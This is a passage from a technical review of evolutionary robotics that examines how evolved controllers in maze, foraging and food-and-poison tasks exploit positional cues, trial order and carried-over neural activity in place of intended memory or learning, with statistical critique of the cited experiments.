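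### Taking positional memory away

If positional memory keeps internal memory from evolving, making positional memory useless should help internal memory evolve. Carvalho and Nolfi tried two ways of doing this.

They first narrowed the corridors to 29 cm. The robot was 17 cm across, so it had only 12 cm of room to move sideways, compared with at least 80 cm in the original maze. As they expected, the robots no longer evolved the positional strategy. But most runs now produced robots that could reach only one of the four destinations, and these succeeded in about a quarter of trials. Collisions and robots getting stuck had little effect on the scores, so the poor results were not simply due to the difficulty of driving in a narrow space. Scores were significantly lower than in the wide maze for all three versions of the network (p < 0.001 for the reactive and continuous versions, p = 0.01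 for the recurrent one).

Two of the ten recurrent runs did better. Their best robots could reach three destinations and succeeded in about three quarters of trials, roughly as often as the best reactive robot in the wide maze. If the narrow corridors ruled out positional memory, these two robots must have had an incomplete internal record of the lights. Internal memory can therefore begin to evolve without positional memory, but it did so in only two runs, and neither robot did as well as the best robots in the wide maze.

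In the second experiment, the corridors kept their normal width, but at each 50-millisecond step there was a 15% chance that the simulator would move the robot 3 to 9 cm to the left or right and turn it by up to 15 degrees. This happened about three times a second. If a robot did nothing to correct for these movements, its sideways position would have a standard deviation of about 11 cm after one second and 34 cm after ten, which is enough to erase most of the information stored in its position.

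Reactive robots that evolved with shoves scored very low. The continuous and recurrent versions also did significantly worse than those that evolved without shoves (p < 0.001), even though Carvalho and Nolfi switched the shoves off for the final test.

These results count against the idea that positional memory is the main obstacle, because internal memory still did not evolve well when positional memory was useless. But they fit the more general argument about deception. Ollion and colleagues suspected that the score does not reward the steps towards evolving a memory, which would explain a population of robots that all go to one destination.

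### Why internal memory was hard to evolve

Carvalho and Nolfi think the main difficulty is combining memory with steering. Suppose a robot has an internal signal that means "turn left". If it responds to the signal too strongly at the start of the junction, it hits the corner. It must follow the signal in the middle, then avoid turning so sharply towards the end that it hits a wall. It has no sensor for how far through the junction it is, only noisy readings of the distance to nearby walls. The network has to use these readings to determine when memory should override wall avoidance, and it will sometimes get this wrong. A robot with positional memory avoids the problem because the same reactions to the walls work everywhere in the maze.

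Kim's experiments with a single junction are consistent with this explanation. Kim's robot could not steer in the corridor, so memory and steering did not compete. Internal memory evolved, though in finite state machines instead of neural networks. Jakobi's networks are a partial counterexample, because they had to steer and probably still evolved internal memory, although in a simpler maze.

Carvalho and Nolfi's other explanation is that selection favours robots that prepare for a turn early, because a robot can turn left more smoothly if it has already moved to the left. Over many generations, the preparation begins earlier, until it starts while the robot can still see the lights and there is no delay over which it has to remember them. They compare this with fingerspelling in sign language, where the shape of the hand for one letter depends on the letters that follow. In their view, positional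 strategies were bound to evolve in this maze.

### Shoves in half the trials

Carvalho and Nolfi then ran an experiment with the recurrent network in which they applied the shoves in only half of the trials. The robots that evolved this way did significantly better than those that had evolved with shoves in every trial (p = 0.004).

That comparison is less informative than it looks because the final test had no shoves. The comparison group had never faced those conditions while evolving, but the robots evolved with shoves in half their trials had faced them in the other half. Displacing the best of these robots into a wrong basin gives better evidence. It recovered in most cases, even after three seconds without moving, whereas the best recurrent robot from the original experiment never recovered after that long. The two robots did not differ significantly in ordinary trials.

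The best robot used the positional strategy but also kept an internal record of which basin it was in, so that it could return there after a disturbance. This use of memory is easier to combine with steering than an internal "turn left" signal, because the record only has to guide the robot back to its earlier path. Its usual reactions to the walls then take it through the junction.

A simplified calculation suggests why half the trials worked better than all of them. Let fitness be the share of successful trials, with $P_n$ the success rate in normal trials and $P_s$ the rate in trials with shoves. With shoves in half the trials,

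$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}P_n + \tfrac{1}{2}P_s$$

and with shoves in every trial, $F = P_s$. The success rates below are invented, apart from the 25% for a robot that always goes to one destination.

| Controller | Normal trials | Trials with shoves | Fitness, shoves in half | Fitness, shoves in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to one destination | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Positional memory only | 72% | 30% | 51% | 30% |
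| Positional memory and a weak internal record | 72% | 50% | 61% | 50% |

When the shoves affect only half the trials, positional memory raises fitness by 26 points, and the internal record then adds 10 more. When they affect every trial, positional memory raises fitness by only 5 points. Over 16 trials, the measured success rate of a robot with a true rate of 25% has a standard error of about 11 points, so selection could easily fail to favor a gain of 5. Evolution would then have trouble reaching positional memory, even though adding the internal record afterwards would raise fitness by another 20 points.

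### Does positional memory have to come first?

Carvalho and Nolfi also argue that positional memory promotes the evolution of internal memory. Part of their evidence comes from their most successful run with shoves in half the trials. They tested its best robot every 50 generations from generation 1,500 to 2,000. Performance improved in trials without shoves before it improved in trials with them, and the difference was significant from generation 1,500 to 1,800, except at generation 1,700.

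This is weak evidence for a causal link. It comes from a single run, and almost any robot will do better when nobody moves it into the wrong basin. The same pattern could appear if the two abilities developed independently and recovery was harder.

Another of their experiments tests the order more directly. Recurrent robots evolved for 2,000 generations without shoves and then for 2,000 with them, so they had time to evolve positional memory before they needed anything else. If having it first were enough, they should have done better than robots that faced shoves from the start, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.36). With ten runs in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

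The two experiments together favour the narrower claim that positional memory helps internal memory evolve if it continues to earn points while internal memory develops. Once the shoves began in the second experiment, the positional strategy lost most of its value, so selection no longer did much to preserve it. When half the trials included shoves, selection rewarded both kinds of memory throughout.

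### How much ten runs can prove

Ten runs are enough to show that something can evolve, because this takes only one example. One robot returned to its original path after being displaced, so a hybrid controller is possible. A reactive robot scored 71.7%, so most trials in the maze can be solved without internal memory.

Showing that a solution does not evolve takes more than ten runs. If an effective internal memory evolved in 20% of runs with narrow corridors, ten runs would still miss it 11% of the time. No recurrent robot in the narrow maze came close to a perfect score, but at the 95% confidence level this rules out only success rates above about 26%. The contrast with the wide maze is also less clear than it seems. If four of ten runs in the wide maze had come close to perfect and none of ten in the narrow maze had, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.09. The general fall in scores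 is well established, but the absence of any excellent internal solution could be partly due to chance. A population larger than 20, or more generations, might also change the result.

It is also uncertain whether a robot could master this maze with internal memory alone. Carvalho and Nolfi wrote in 2016 that the existence of such a solution "cannot be taken for granted". Pezzulo and Nolfi later outlined a solution with two internal states, one recording the lights and the other recording whether the robot has passed the first junction. The robot drives forward in the corridors and uses both states to decide which way to turn at each junction. This should work in principle, but the outline does not address the conflict between memory and wall avoidance. Pezzulo and Nolfi discuss the same maze experiments, so their agreement with the earlier conclusions is not an independent replication.

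The double maze may be difficult for reasons unrelated to positional memory. Carvalho and Nolfi mention that Blynel and Floreano had evolved robots that could remember a target's location from one trial to the next in a simple T-maze, but not in a double one. Separating the effect of positional memory from the difficulty of this maze would require experiments in other tasks.

### The remedies that remain untested

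Carvalho and Nolfi tried neither novelty search nor a reward for memory, so their results do not show that the remedies in the two papers they criticise fail. Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, distinguish goal refiners, which change which controllers count as good solutions, from process helpers, which are meant to make the search more efficient. Doncieux (2014), in *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics*, adds that a process helper does not change which solutions are best.

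Narrow corridors and shoves act like goal refiners, because they make positional memory a bad solution. They do nothing to help the population find a better one. Doncieux classes the encouragement of diverse behaviour as a process helper. In his laboratory's version, the algorithm maximises two quantities for each controller $X$, its fitness and its average difference from the rest of the population:

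$$f(X) \quad\text{and}\quad D(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{Y} d(X,Y)$$

Here $N$ is the number of controllers and $d(X,Y)$ measures how differently $X$ and $Y$ behave, for example by the distance between their final positions. Novelty search goes further and drops $f$ altogether. In the narrow maze, where most robots went to a single destination, either method would favour a robot that went somewhere else, even to the wrong place. This might be enough for internal memory to begin evolving, and the narrow maze would be a good place to test that.

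The two sides may also have had different reactive solutions in mind. A robot that always turns left treats all lights alike, which leaves a memory nothing to build on. The robots in the double maze already responded to the lights and kept the results distinct, and an internal record could improve on that without replacing it. It is quite possible that the first kind of solution stops memory from evolving and the second helps it evolve.

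In a wide maze, novelty search would not necessarily produce internal memory either. If the algorithm compares robots by where they end up, a robot that reaches a new destination by following a wall is as novel as one that gets there by remembering the lights. Even if the method produced robots that reach all four destinations, the experimenter would still have to displace them to find out how they did it.

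## Exploiting the order of trials instead of learning

In one experiment on learning, simulated agents had to find out by tasting which foods were poisonous. The networks mentioned earlier that followed the alternation of edible and poisonous items came from this experiment. They didn't respond to the items at all, whereas a robot that uses its position as memory still has to respond to the lights.

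### The food and poison experiment

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a neural network changes its weights to learn a new one. Each of their agents lives for 30 days, through three summers and three winters of five days each. Summer and winter each have four items of their own, two nutritious and two poisonous. The agent meets each of the current season's items once a day and either eats or ignores it, so it makes 120 decisions in its lifetime.

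Fitness rises with each nutritious item the agent eats and falls with each poisonous one. Ellefsen and colleagues scale fitness so that an agent that eats everything or nothing scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%. Because there are as many poisonous items as nutritious ones, the score is the share of correct decisions.

For each generation, the program randomly selects which items are nutritious. The network has one input for each of the eight items, plus a reward input and a punishment input. The reward input fires when the agent eats a nutritious item, and the punishment input fires when it eats a poisonous one. Neither fires when the agent ignores an item.

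The networks learn through neuromodulation, in which certain neurons control how fast other connections change. For neuron $i$, the rule has two steps:

$$m_i = \varphi\Big(\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,a_j\Big), \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, m_i\, a_i\, a_j$$

The first step adds up the signals that neuron $i$ receives from modulatory neurons, and $\varphi$ keeps the total $m_i$ between −1 and 1. The second step changes each ordinary connection into neuron $i$ according to $m_i$ and the activity $a$ of the two neurons it joins. The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.04.

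Suppose an agent eats an unfamiliar item and gets a reward. If the reward input drives a modulatory neuron, $m_i$ becomes positive, and the connection between the item's input and the decision to eat grows stronger. After a punishment, $m_i$ can become negative and weaken the same connection. None of this wiring exists at the start, so evolution has to connect the reward and punishment inputs to modulatory neurons, and those neurons to the right places in the rest of the network.

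### Networks that ignored the food

According to Lehman and colleagues, this experiment produced high-scoring networks with almost no connections or internal neurons. The networks ignored most of their sensory input and had evolved to switch between eating and not eating based on their most recent reward, which worked because food and poison always alternated.

One such rule is "eat unless the last item brought a reward". After eating food, the agent ignores the next item, which is poison. Ignoring it brings no reward, so the agent eats the item after that, which is food. If the first item in its life is poison, the agent eats it and is punished, then eats the next item, which is food, and makes no more mistakes.

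As with the alternating lamp, the rule depends on a trace of the last result, but Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the trace was leftover neural activity or a changed weight. Either way, the network doesn't need the item inputs or most of the wiring that real learning requires.

The exploit also scored higher than learning would have, at least if lifetimes were as long as in the published experiment. An agent that tastes every unfamiliar item eats each of the four poisons once, so it makes 4 mistakes in 120 decisions and scores 96.7%. The alternating agent scores at least 99.2%. Even if a perfect learner had evolved, selection would have favoured the alternating agent, which learns nothing about food. In one version of the experiment, Ellefsen and colleagues also selected for networks with few connections, and there the exploit would have had both a higher score and fewer connections.

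### Why new poisons in every generation did not help

Randomising which items were food and which were poison was a precaution against a different shortcut. If the assignment had been the same in every generation, selection could have built it into the genotype, and agents would have been born avoiding the poisonous items.

But the alternating rule uses only the class of the previous item, not $L$ or $i_t$. Under alternation, $c_t$ is always the opposite of $c_{t-1}$, whatever $L$ is. An apple can be food in one generation and poison in the next, and the sequence of classes stays the same. For this to happen, the program must have ordered the items after deciding which were edible, and reordered them for each new assignment.

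Random order removes the pattern, and Lehman and colleagues report that it solved the problem easily.

### The paper, the anecdote and the catalogue

The 2015 paper doesn't contain this story. Ellefsen and colleagues write that an agent meets the day's four items in random order, and they don't mention alternation or networks that ignored the food. The sparser of their two groups of networks had a median of 35.5 connections, far more than the "almost none" in the story. Most likely, the exploit evolved in an earlier version of the experiment and the researchers randomized the order to fix it.

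The evidence for the alternation, the nearly empty networks and the reversed reward therefore comes from the later account by Lehman and colleagues. Clune is an author of both papers, so the account is probably first-hand. However, it doesn't give scores or the number of runs, so it is unclear how often the exploit evolved.

A third version appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such cases. Its one-line entry describes neural networks that evolved to classify edible and poisonous mushrooms, but exploited the alternating order and "didn't actually learn any features of the input images". The entry credits Lehman and colleagues but cites the 2015 paper as the original source, although that paper doesn't describe the exploit.

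Each item had its own input neuron and was not presented as an image. Ellefsen and colleagues explain that the network stands for a stage of processing after object recognition. The mushrooms seem to come from an aside in which Lehman and colleagues give an apple and a mushroom as examples of edible and poisonous objects.

The change matters because it leaves out how the agents were able to follow the alternation. They received a reward signal, and something in the network carried its effect over to the next decision. An ordinary image classifier, like a reactive controller, has no memory and so cannot exploit the order of trials in this way.

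### How much a shuffled order gives away

Some kinds of "random order" leave part of the pattern in place. Let $q$ be the chance that the next item belongs to a different class from the last one. Suppose a controller eats the next item if the last one was poison and ignores it otherwise. This rule is right exactly when the class switches, so its success rate is $q$, which is 100% under strict alternation and 50% if the program tosses a fair coin for each item.

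Values of $q$ below 50% are no safer. When the same class tends to repeat, the opposite rule succeeds with probability $1-q$.

Experimenters often shuffle a balanced block instead of tossing coins, as Ellefsen and colleagues did with their two foods and two poisons a day. In a block of $n$ foods and $n$ poisons, any item leaves $2n-1$ others, of which $n$ belong to the other class. Each of them is equally likely to come next, so within the block

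$$q = \frac{n}{2n-1}$$

This is 67% for $n = 2$ and 57% for $n = 4$. The first item of a new block is independent of the last item of the old one, so there the rule is right half the time. Over many blocks its average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left((2n-1)\cdot\frac{n}{2n-1} + \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4n}$$

A controller that can count does better. If it has recorded the class of every item so far in the block, it can guess that the next item belongs to whichever class has more items left. After two poisons and one food in a block of four, for example, the last item must be food. No strategy that ignores the identity of the items can beat this one.

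| Foods and poisons in each block | Chance of a switch within the block | "Eat if the last was poison", over many blocks | Counting what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 of each | 67% | 62.5% | 71% |
| 4 of each | 57% | 56% | 67% |
| 10 of each | 53% | 52.5% | 62% |

Larger blocks soon make the simple rule useless, but counting still pays with ten of each.

The agents in the food experiment couldn't have collected all of this, because they found out whether an item was food or poison only by eating it. The rule "eat unless the last item brought a reward" was nearly perfect under alternation. When two foods and two poisons are shuffled, it makes the right choice 54% of the time on average across the six possible orders, which is barely better than chance.

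The last column also provides a check on the published results. The median score was 94% for networks that evolved with a cost for connections and 78% for those without. Both exceed 71%, so typical networks in both groups must have responded to the items themselves. The control networks that evolved without neuromodulation had medians of 72% and 70%. They are unlikely to have kept a perfect count, but scores so close to the limit do not prove that they had learned which items to eat.

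Balanced blocks are useful because, with coin tosses, all four items would belong to the same class on one day in eight. An experimenter who wants the balance can calculate the score a controller could get from the order alone and use that, instead of 50%, as the score to beat.

### Networks that could learn on only one timetable

The same problem had come up more than twenty years earlier. In *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, first published in 1992, Baxter (2025) evolved networks that had to learn the four possible functions from one binary input to one binary output. For each function, the program showed the network both inputs with their correct outputs, one pair after the other. It then withheld the outputs and tested whether the network could supply them.

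In the first experiments, the functions always came in the same order, and so did the two pairs within each function. The network also went through the same number of updates every time it received a pair. The evolved networks learned correctly under exactly these conditions but failed when Baxter varied them even slightly.

This is a milder failure than ignoring the food. Baxter describes setting the hidden neurons and the changeable weights to random values before each function, which should have kept a network from reciting a fixed series of answers. The networks probably did take the answers from the training pairs, but by a procedure that worked on only one timetable. (With such resets, it is hard to see why the order of the functions mattered, as Baxter says it did.)

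To remedy this, Baxter tested every network several times per generation, each time with a random order of functions and pairs and a random number of updates between four and eight. He tried two to six tests and found that five was the smallest number that consistently produced general learners.

Baxter gives two reasons why evolution didn't just adapt the networks to those five sets of conditions. The conditions changed from one generation to the next, so a network that suited only its own five would have had offspring that did badly. And for these networks, learning under five different sets of conditions seemed to be about as hard as learning under all of them. The second reason might not hold for other tasks. Ellefsen and colleagues used a similar method, with four lifetimes per agent and new ones in each generation.

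With the new procedure, four of Baxter's five runs produced a network that learned perfectly in all 7,680 combinations of conditions and starting values that he checked. In a typical run, though, the best network scored perfectly on its own generation's tests several generations before any network could learn under all conditions. During those generations, only the wider check revealed that the best network still failed under some conditions.

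### Rewards that stay put

A schedule can also be predictable because it changes too rarely. Matsuda, Hubert and Ikegami (2014), in *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism*, simulated robots in a T-maze with a reward in one arm and a punishment in the other. A cue at the junction, which the robot could feel with its whiskers, indicated the correct arm. An evolutionary algorithm set 49 parameters, such as learning rates, and each robot then had 100 trials to learn what the cue meant.

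The reward changed sides every five trials, so $q$ was about 20%. A robot that ignored the cue and went wherever the reward had been on the previous trial would have been right about 80% of the time. Matsuda and colleagues describe such a mechanism. In their explanation, the robot learns one association that takes it back to the reward's previous location and another that makes it follow the cue, and the first supports its behaviour until it has acquired the second. They treat returning to the previous location as part of how the robot learns, which is fair, because it is a form of learning. But the cue was there to test a different form, and a success rate of 80% would not show which one the robot had used.

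All 100 trials also began from the same position. When Matsuda and colleagues changed the environment, some robots dropped to 0% success, while others coped well. Relying on the order of the rewards can't explain that drop, since a robot that did so should still have been right most of the time. It seems more likely that the failing robots' movements were fitted too closely to one starting point and one maze.

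### Fixed starts and fixed durations

If every trial begins in the same place and the simulation has no noise, the same actions always have the same results. A controller can then use a fixed series of movements instead of sensors. Togelius and Lucas tested how well this works in *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*. One of their neural networks received only the time since the start. Another received the car's speed, its distance from the walls and the direction of the next checkpoint.

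Each run lasted 500 time steps, and the score was the number of checkpoints the car passed, with five per lap. Togelius and Lucas evolved each type of controller ten times from a fixed start and ten times from starts that varied in position and heading (by up to 30 degrees). The table gives the average score of the best controllers.

| Controller | Fixed start | Varied start |
|---|---|---|
| Network with only a clock | 2.72 | 0.17 |
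| Fixed list of 500 actions | 2.23 | 1.36 |
| Network with sensors | 13.59 | 12.4 |

From a fixed start, most of the networks whose only input was a clock drove into the walls at the right speed and angle to bounce a little more than halfway round the track. They could not do this from varied starts, and mostly drove in circles. The networks with sensors lost only 9% of their score when the starts varied. Togelius and Lucas left out the sensors on purpose, so this was not an unintended solution, but the fixed start let a network without sensors score a fifth as much as one with them.

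Controllers sometimes evolve to rely on fixed trials even though nobody intended it. *PCE simulation toolkit* describes pairs of simulated agents that must find each other by touch and stay in contact. With networks of one or two neurons, some agents solved the trials on which they had evolved, but none could cope with other starting positions. Even with three neurons, only 2 of 40 runs produced agents that could. In *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution*, controllers that evolved from randomly varied starting states generalised better in every comparison than those that evolved from fixed ones.

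A limited range of starting positions doesn't always lead to this kind of overfitting. *The role of signal in saltatory pursuit of cryptic stationary targets* describes a test of 238 successful foragers, simulated agents that search for a hidden target. Each was tested from 5,400 starting positions, 4,500 of them outside the range it had met during evolution. Most of the strategies still worked well from these unfamiliar positions.

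### Long patterns and fading ones

A controller can exploit a regular schedule only if it can keep track of it. In *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, simulated animals evolved to predict the next digit in a repeating string of ones and zeros. The example animal predicted every digit correctly when the string was three digits long, but failed to learn a 729-digit string and answered "one" every time. Predicting the pattern was the intended task here, but the result suggests that controllers are likely to evolve to exploit short cycles, such as alternating food and poison, rather than long ones.

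Some researchers deliberately build a regularity into the task. Chaumont and Adami (2016), in *Evolution of sustained foraging in three-dimensional environments with physics*, evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual animals that had to reach one food source after another, a behavior known to be hard to evolve from scratch. They first placed the food in a basic pattern, then made the placement more random over the generations. Early animals could exploit the pattern, but later generations could rely on it less and less and had to head for the food itself.

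## Carrying neural activity from one trial to the next

A controller needs some trace of earlier trials to follow a pattern in their order. The activity of its neurons can provide that trace if nothing resets it between trials. Carried activation is activity left from one trial that affects behaviour in the next. Several evolved controllers have used it to pass tests of learning without changing any connection weights.

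### How activity outlasts a trial

Most of these controllers are CTRNNs. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, use the standard equation for the state $y_i$ of neuron $i$:

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau_i}\Big(I_i - y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,z_j\Big), \qquad z_j = \sigma(y_j + \theta_j)$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $\theta_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $I_i$ is the input from the sensors. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the state of neuron $j$ into an output $z_j$ between 0 and 1. The time constant $\tau_i$ determines how slowly the neuron responds. It is a length of time here, whereas it was a fraction in the equation for the double maze.

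Activity can carry over from one trial to the next if it decays slowly. A neuron that receives no input follows $y(t) = y(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is its time constant. If $\tau$ is 100 seconds, 82% of the neuron's state remains after a 20-second trial and 14% after ten trials. If $\tau$ is one second, almost none remains after one trial.

A neuron can also hold its state indefinitely by exciting itself. Suppose its only input is its own output, through a connection of weight $w$. Its state stops changing when

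$$y = w\,\sigma(y + \theta)$$

With a weight of 8 and a bias of −4, three states satisfy this equation: about 0.17, exactly 4 and about 7.83. The middle one is unstable. If $y$ is slightly above 4, the self-excitation exceeds the decay and $y$ rises to 7.83, and if it is slightly below 4, it falls to 0.17. The neuron is bistable (it has two stable states), so it can store one bit as long as nothing pushes $y$ past 4.

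Bistability in a single neuron requires a self-connection above 4. The slope of $\sigma$ is never more than 1/4, so the slope of the right-hand side is never more than $w/4$. The two sides can be equal at more than one value of $y$ only if $w/4$ exceeds 1. The bias also has to be in the right range, which is about −5.07 to −2.93 for a weight of 8. Neurons with weaker self-connections can still form a bistable circuit by exciting one another.

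A sensor can set such a memory. With the bias at −4, a steady input above about 1.07 removes the lower stable state, and the neuron's state begins to rise. An input of 2 raises it from 0.17 to beyond 4 in roughly three time constants, and it stays high after the input ends.

If the program sets $y$ to zero before every trial, the neuron always settles at 0.17. A controller in the road sign task could treat that state as "turn right" and would only need a left light to switch it. Without the reset, the neuron would still hold the previous trial's answer, so the controller would also need a right light to switch it back. In a task with independent trials, not resetting the activity can make the test harder.

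### Remembering where the reward was

In 1994, Yamauchi and Beer evolved CTRNNs with fixed weights that could generate and learn short sequences of ones and zeros. They compared the task to a rat's series of left and right turns in a maze. Blynel and Floreano describe the reinforcement signal as just an input neuron whose value switched between zero and one. Yamauchi and Beer found that this signal altered the course of the network's activity until the network produced the desired sequence.

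Blynel, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, considered those tasks very artificial and moved the idea to simulated robots. One experiment used the track described earlier, with a reward area at one end. The best fitness levelled off at a high value after about 40 generations on average. An early version of the fitness function had rewarded only time in the reward area, and the robots that evolved collected points at only one end. Blynel and Floreano then subtracted the difference between the points earned at the two ends from the total, so a robot that earned points at only one end scored zero.

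The other experiment used a T-maze with the reward in the left or right arm. Each robot had four series of five trials, and the reward stayed in one arm throughout a series. The first trial of each series was long enough to explore the whole maze. The next four were half as long, and a poison area in the arm without the reward killed the robot on contact. Blynel set all neuron states to zero between series but not between trials.

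Fitness was the number of the 20 trials that ended with the robot in the reward area. A robot that kept nothing from one trial to the next could find the reward in the four exploratory trials but in only about half of the other sixteen, for an average score of about 12. Six of the ten evolutionary runs produced robots that scored 20, and the best fitness in the other four was around 16.

Blynel then looked for where one successful network stored the memory. At the end of the first trial, most of the network's internal neurons were in similar states wherever the reward had been. One neuron clearly differed. Its state was −1.27 after a reward on the left and 2.11 after a reward on the right. To test its role, Blynel started the robot 51 times with this neuron set to values from −2.5 to 2.5 and every other neuron set to zero. The robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right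 whenever it was above −0.1.

This is better evidence than the robot's score, because Blynel changed the robot's choice without letting it experience the reward. It also explains why the robot turned right by default, since a reset left the neuron at zero, just above the switching point. The test doesn't show whether the neuron's state faded slowly or belonged to a bistable circuit. The robot would switch sharply between left and right in either case, because the maze has only two arms to choose from.

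Blynel and Floreano (2003), in *Exploring the T-Maze*, tested controllers for the simple maze on a real robot. They also tried a double T-maze, which seems to have been too hard.

Tuci, Quinn and Harvey worked on a harder version of Yamauchi and Beer's landmark task. Their simulated robot had to approach a light in some environments and avoid it in others, depending on where the reward area was. Blynel wrote that they succeeded only with a complex fitness function designed for the task, and suspected that the task was hard because the robot had to use the same sensors for two opposite behaviours.

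A personal blog post, *evolving integrated controllers using* (2009), says that Yamauchi and Beer failed in 1994 to evolve a single network that could both behave and learn, and so recommended evolving separate modules. It credits Harvey and others with later evolving an integrated CTRNN for a simulated Khepera. If that account is right, fixed-weight learning was possible in a single network, but the first attempt to evolve it didn't find it.

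### Learning which food is edible

In 2007, Phattanasri and colleagues published a fuller analysis of fixed-weight learning. Their agent meets two kinds of food, which it can tell apart by smell. Only the first kind is edible in environment A, and only the second in environment B. The agent smells a food, opens or closes its mouth, and after a delay receives a positive or negative signal depending on whether the action was correct. The environment can change without warning.

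Three simpler strategies could pass for learning if the trials were badly arranged. An agent could always do the same thing, always eat one kind of food and refuse the other, or ignore the smell and repeat its last action if the result was good. Each is right half the time on fully random sequences but scores higher on uneven ones. To keep these strategies from taking over the population, Phattanasri and colleagues tested every network on all possible sequences of smells of a given length. They did not count the first trial, in which the agent could only guess.

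They began with sequences of two trials and lengthened them in stages to eight, because networks that evolved on short sequences often failed on longer ones. The networks' activity drifted as the sequence went on, and they eventually stopped responding to a change of environment. More than 100 preliminary evolutionary runs suggested that learning would not evolve without this gradual lengthening, the weighting of trials and an adjustment that made the score less sensitive to the exact timing of mouth movements.

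Neural activity was reset at the start of each sequence but not between trials. Eight of ten runs succeeded with three neurons, seven of ten with four, and eight of 12 with six. The best three-neuron network scored 99.97% on ten-trial sequences, which were longer than any used during its evolution. It also passed a selection of tests with up to 50 trials.

With no input, this network is bistable, and its memory of the environment is the basin of attraction its activity occupies. Suppose the agent is in environment A and smells the first food. It opens its mouth and receives a positive signal, and the activity stays in the same basin. If the environment then changes to B, the agent opens its mouth again at the same smell but receives a negative signal, which pushes the activity into the other basin. The agent now keeps its mouth closed when it smells that food. The new basin also gives the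 right response to the second food, so one mistake corrects both responses.

The network's activity often has no time to settle before the next signal arrives, so the two stable states alone don't describe how the network works. Phattanasri and colleagues recorded the activity at the end of each smell and each reinforcement signal and found eight clusters. The transitions between clusters formed a finite state machine, like the ones Kim evolved directly. Other successful runs produced different machines, but all reduced to the same minimal machine.

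In these experiments, the activation carried between trials holds only one bit, such as left or right, or A or B. With three kinds of food, each either edible or not, there would be eight possible environments, which take three bits to distinguish. Phattanasri and colleagues mention that Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey were studying a version of learning modelled on imprinting, in which a young animal learns something irreversibly. That version has a continuous range of possibilities, which two stable states would not be enough to represent.

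### When activity is the memory under study

Blynel and Phattanasri deliberately left the activity in place between trials because they wanted to know whether a network with fixed weights could behave as if it had learned. In many memory experiments, researchers also hope to find lasting activity, but it is then difficult to prove that the controller uses it.

In *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, a single trial covers the agent's visits to all four reward arms. The network's activity starts at zero and is meant to record which arms the agent has already visited. In tests after evolution, the best agents averaged a fitness of 3.65 out of 5. Shuffling the connections among the recurrent neurons at every time step lowered fitness to 2.95, while shuffling any one kind of sensor reading had no significant effect. The paper concludes that the network's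 internal dynamics were essential.

They probably were, but this doesn't show that they acted as memory. Shuffling the connections to the motors, which only turn activity into wheel speeds, lowered fitness just as much, to 2.84. Any of these changes could have impaired the agent's steering.

The paper also reports attempts to decode the agent's route from its neural activity. Activity before the first junction predicted which of the four paths the agent would take with 41% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Activity on the way back identified which of two paths the agent had just taken with only 47% and 55% accuracy, no better than guessing. The paper calls this interesting because the agent needed some knowledge of where it had been. The agent's position may have provided part of that knowledge. It drove back through the home area between visits, so the way it arrived could have affected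 which path it took next.

### When activity stands in for plasticity

Neural activity carried over from one trial to the next is a bigger problem in experiments on synaptic plasticity, because the researcher may attribute a result to weight changes when the carried-over activity produced it.

Phattanasri and colleagues repeated the food task with networks whose weights could change. All the runs with four or five neurons failed, and only two of 15 with six neurons succeeded. Fixed-weight networks of the same size succeeded in eight of 12 runs, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.007). Plasticity may have lowered the success rate partly because evolution had to set 90 parameters instead of 60.

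Phattanasri and colleagues conclude that the weights in even the best plastic network behaved like extra neurons rather than a slow record of experience. The network's average learning rate was 0.23 per time unit, so its weights could change substantially within a few time units, while a trial and the pause after it lasted about 60. When they limited the learning rates to 0.03 to force a more conventional use of plasticity, no run succeeded completely. The best agent from those runs could adjust to one change of environment but not to a change back.

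As a precaution, researchers often evolve networks without plasticity for comparison. Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues did this in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, using a T-maze with a high reward in one arm and a low reward in the other. The agent made 100 trips, and the high reward changed sides after about 50. An agent that always took the same arm and got home safely would have scored about 60, while the best possible average was 98.8.

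Soltoggio and colleagues ran evolution 50 times each with fixed weights, ordinary plasticity and neuromodulation, as in the food and poison experiment. The plastic networks did far better than the fixed-weight ones. In a double maze, the modulated networks also did much better than those with ordinary plasticity. Citing Blynel and Floreano, Soltoggio and colleagues acknowledge that fixed-weight networks could in principle store the reward's location in their activity, but they found such solutions harder to evolve.

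The networks differed from those in the food task, which may be why the results seem to contradict each other. Soltoggio and colleagues used neurons without time constants, so activity could last only by circulating through connections. Their agents also needed memory within a trial, because an agent that turned right on the way out had to turn left on the way home in response to the same signal. Whether activity or plasticity evolves more easily therefore depends on the neurons and the task.

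A comparison with fixed-weight networks can show that activity alone rarely evolves to solve the task, but a plastic network might still use a mixture of activity and changing weights. Soltoggio and colleagues came closer to testing this when they switched off the modulatory neurons in successful networks. The agents crashed no more often in the corridors than before, but none could learn where the high reward was. This suggests that the memory was held in the weights, but it isn't conclusive, because without modulation the weights apparently changed all the time, which could have disrupted a memory held in activity.

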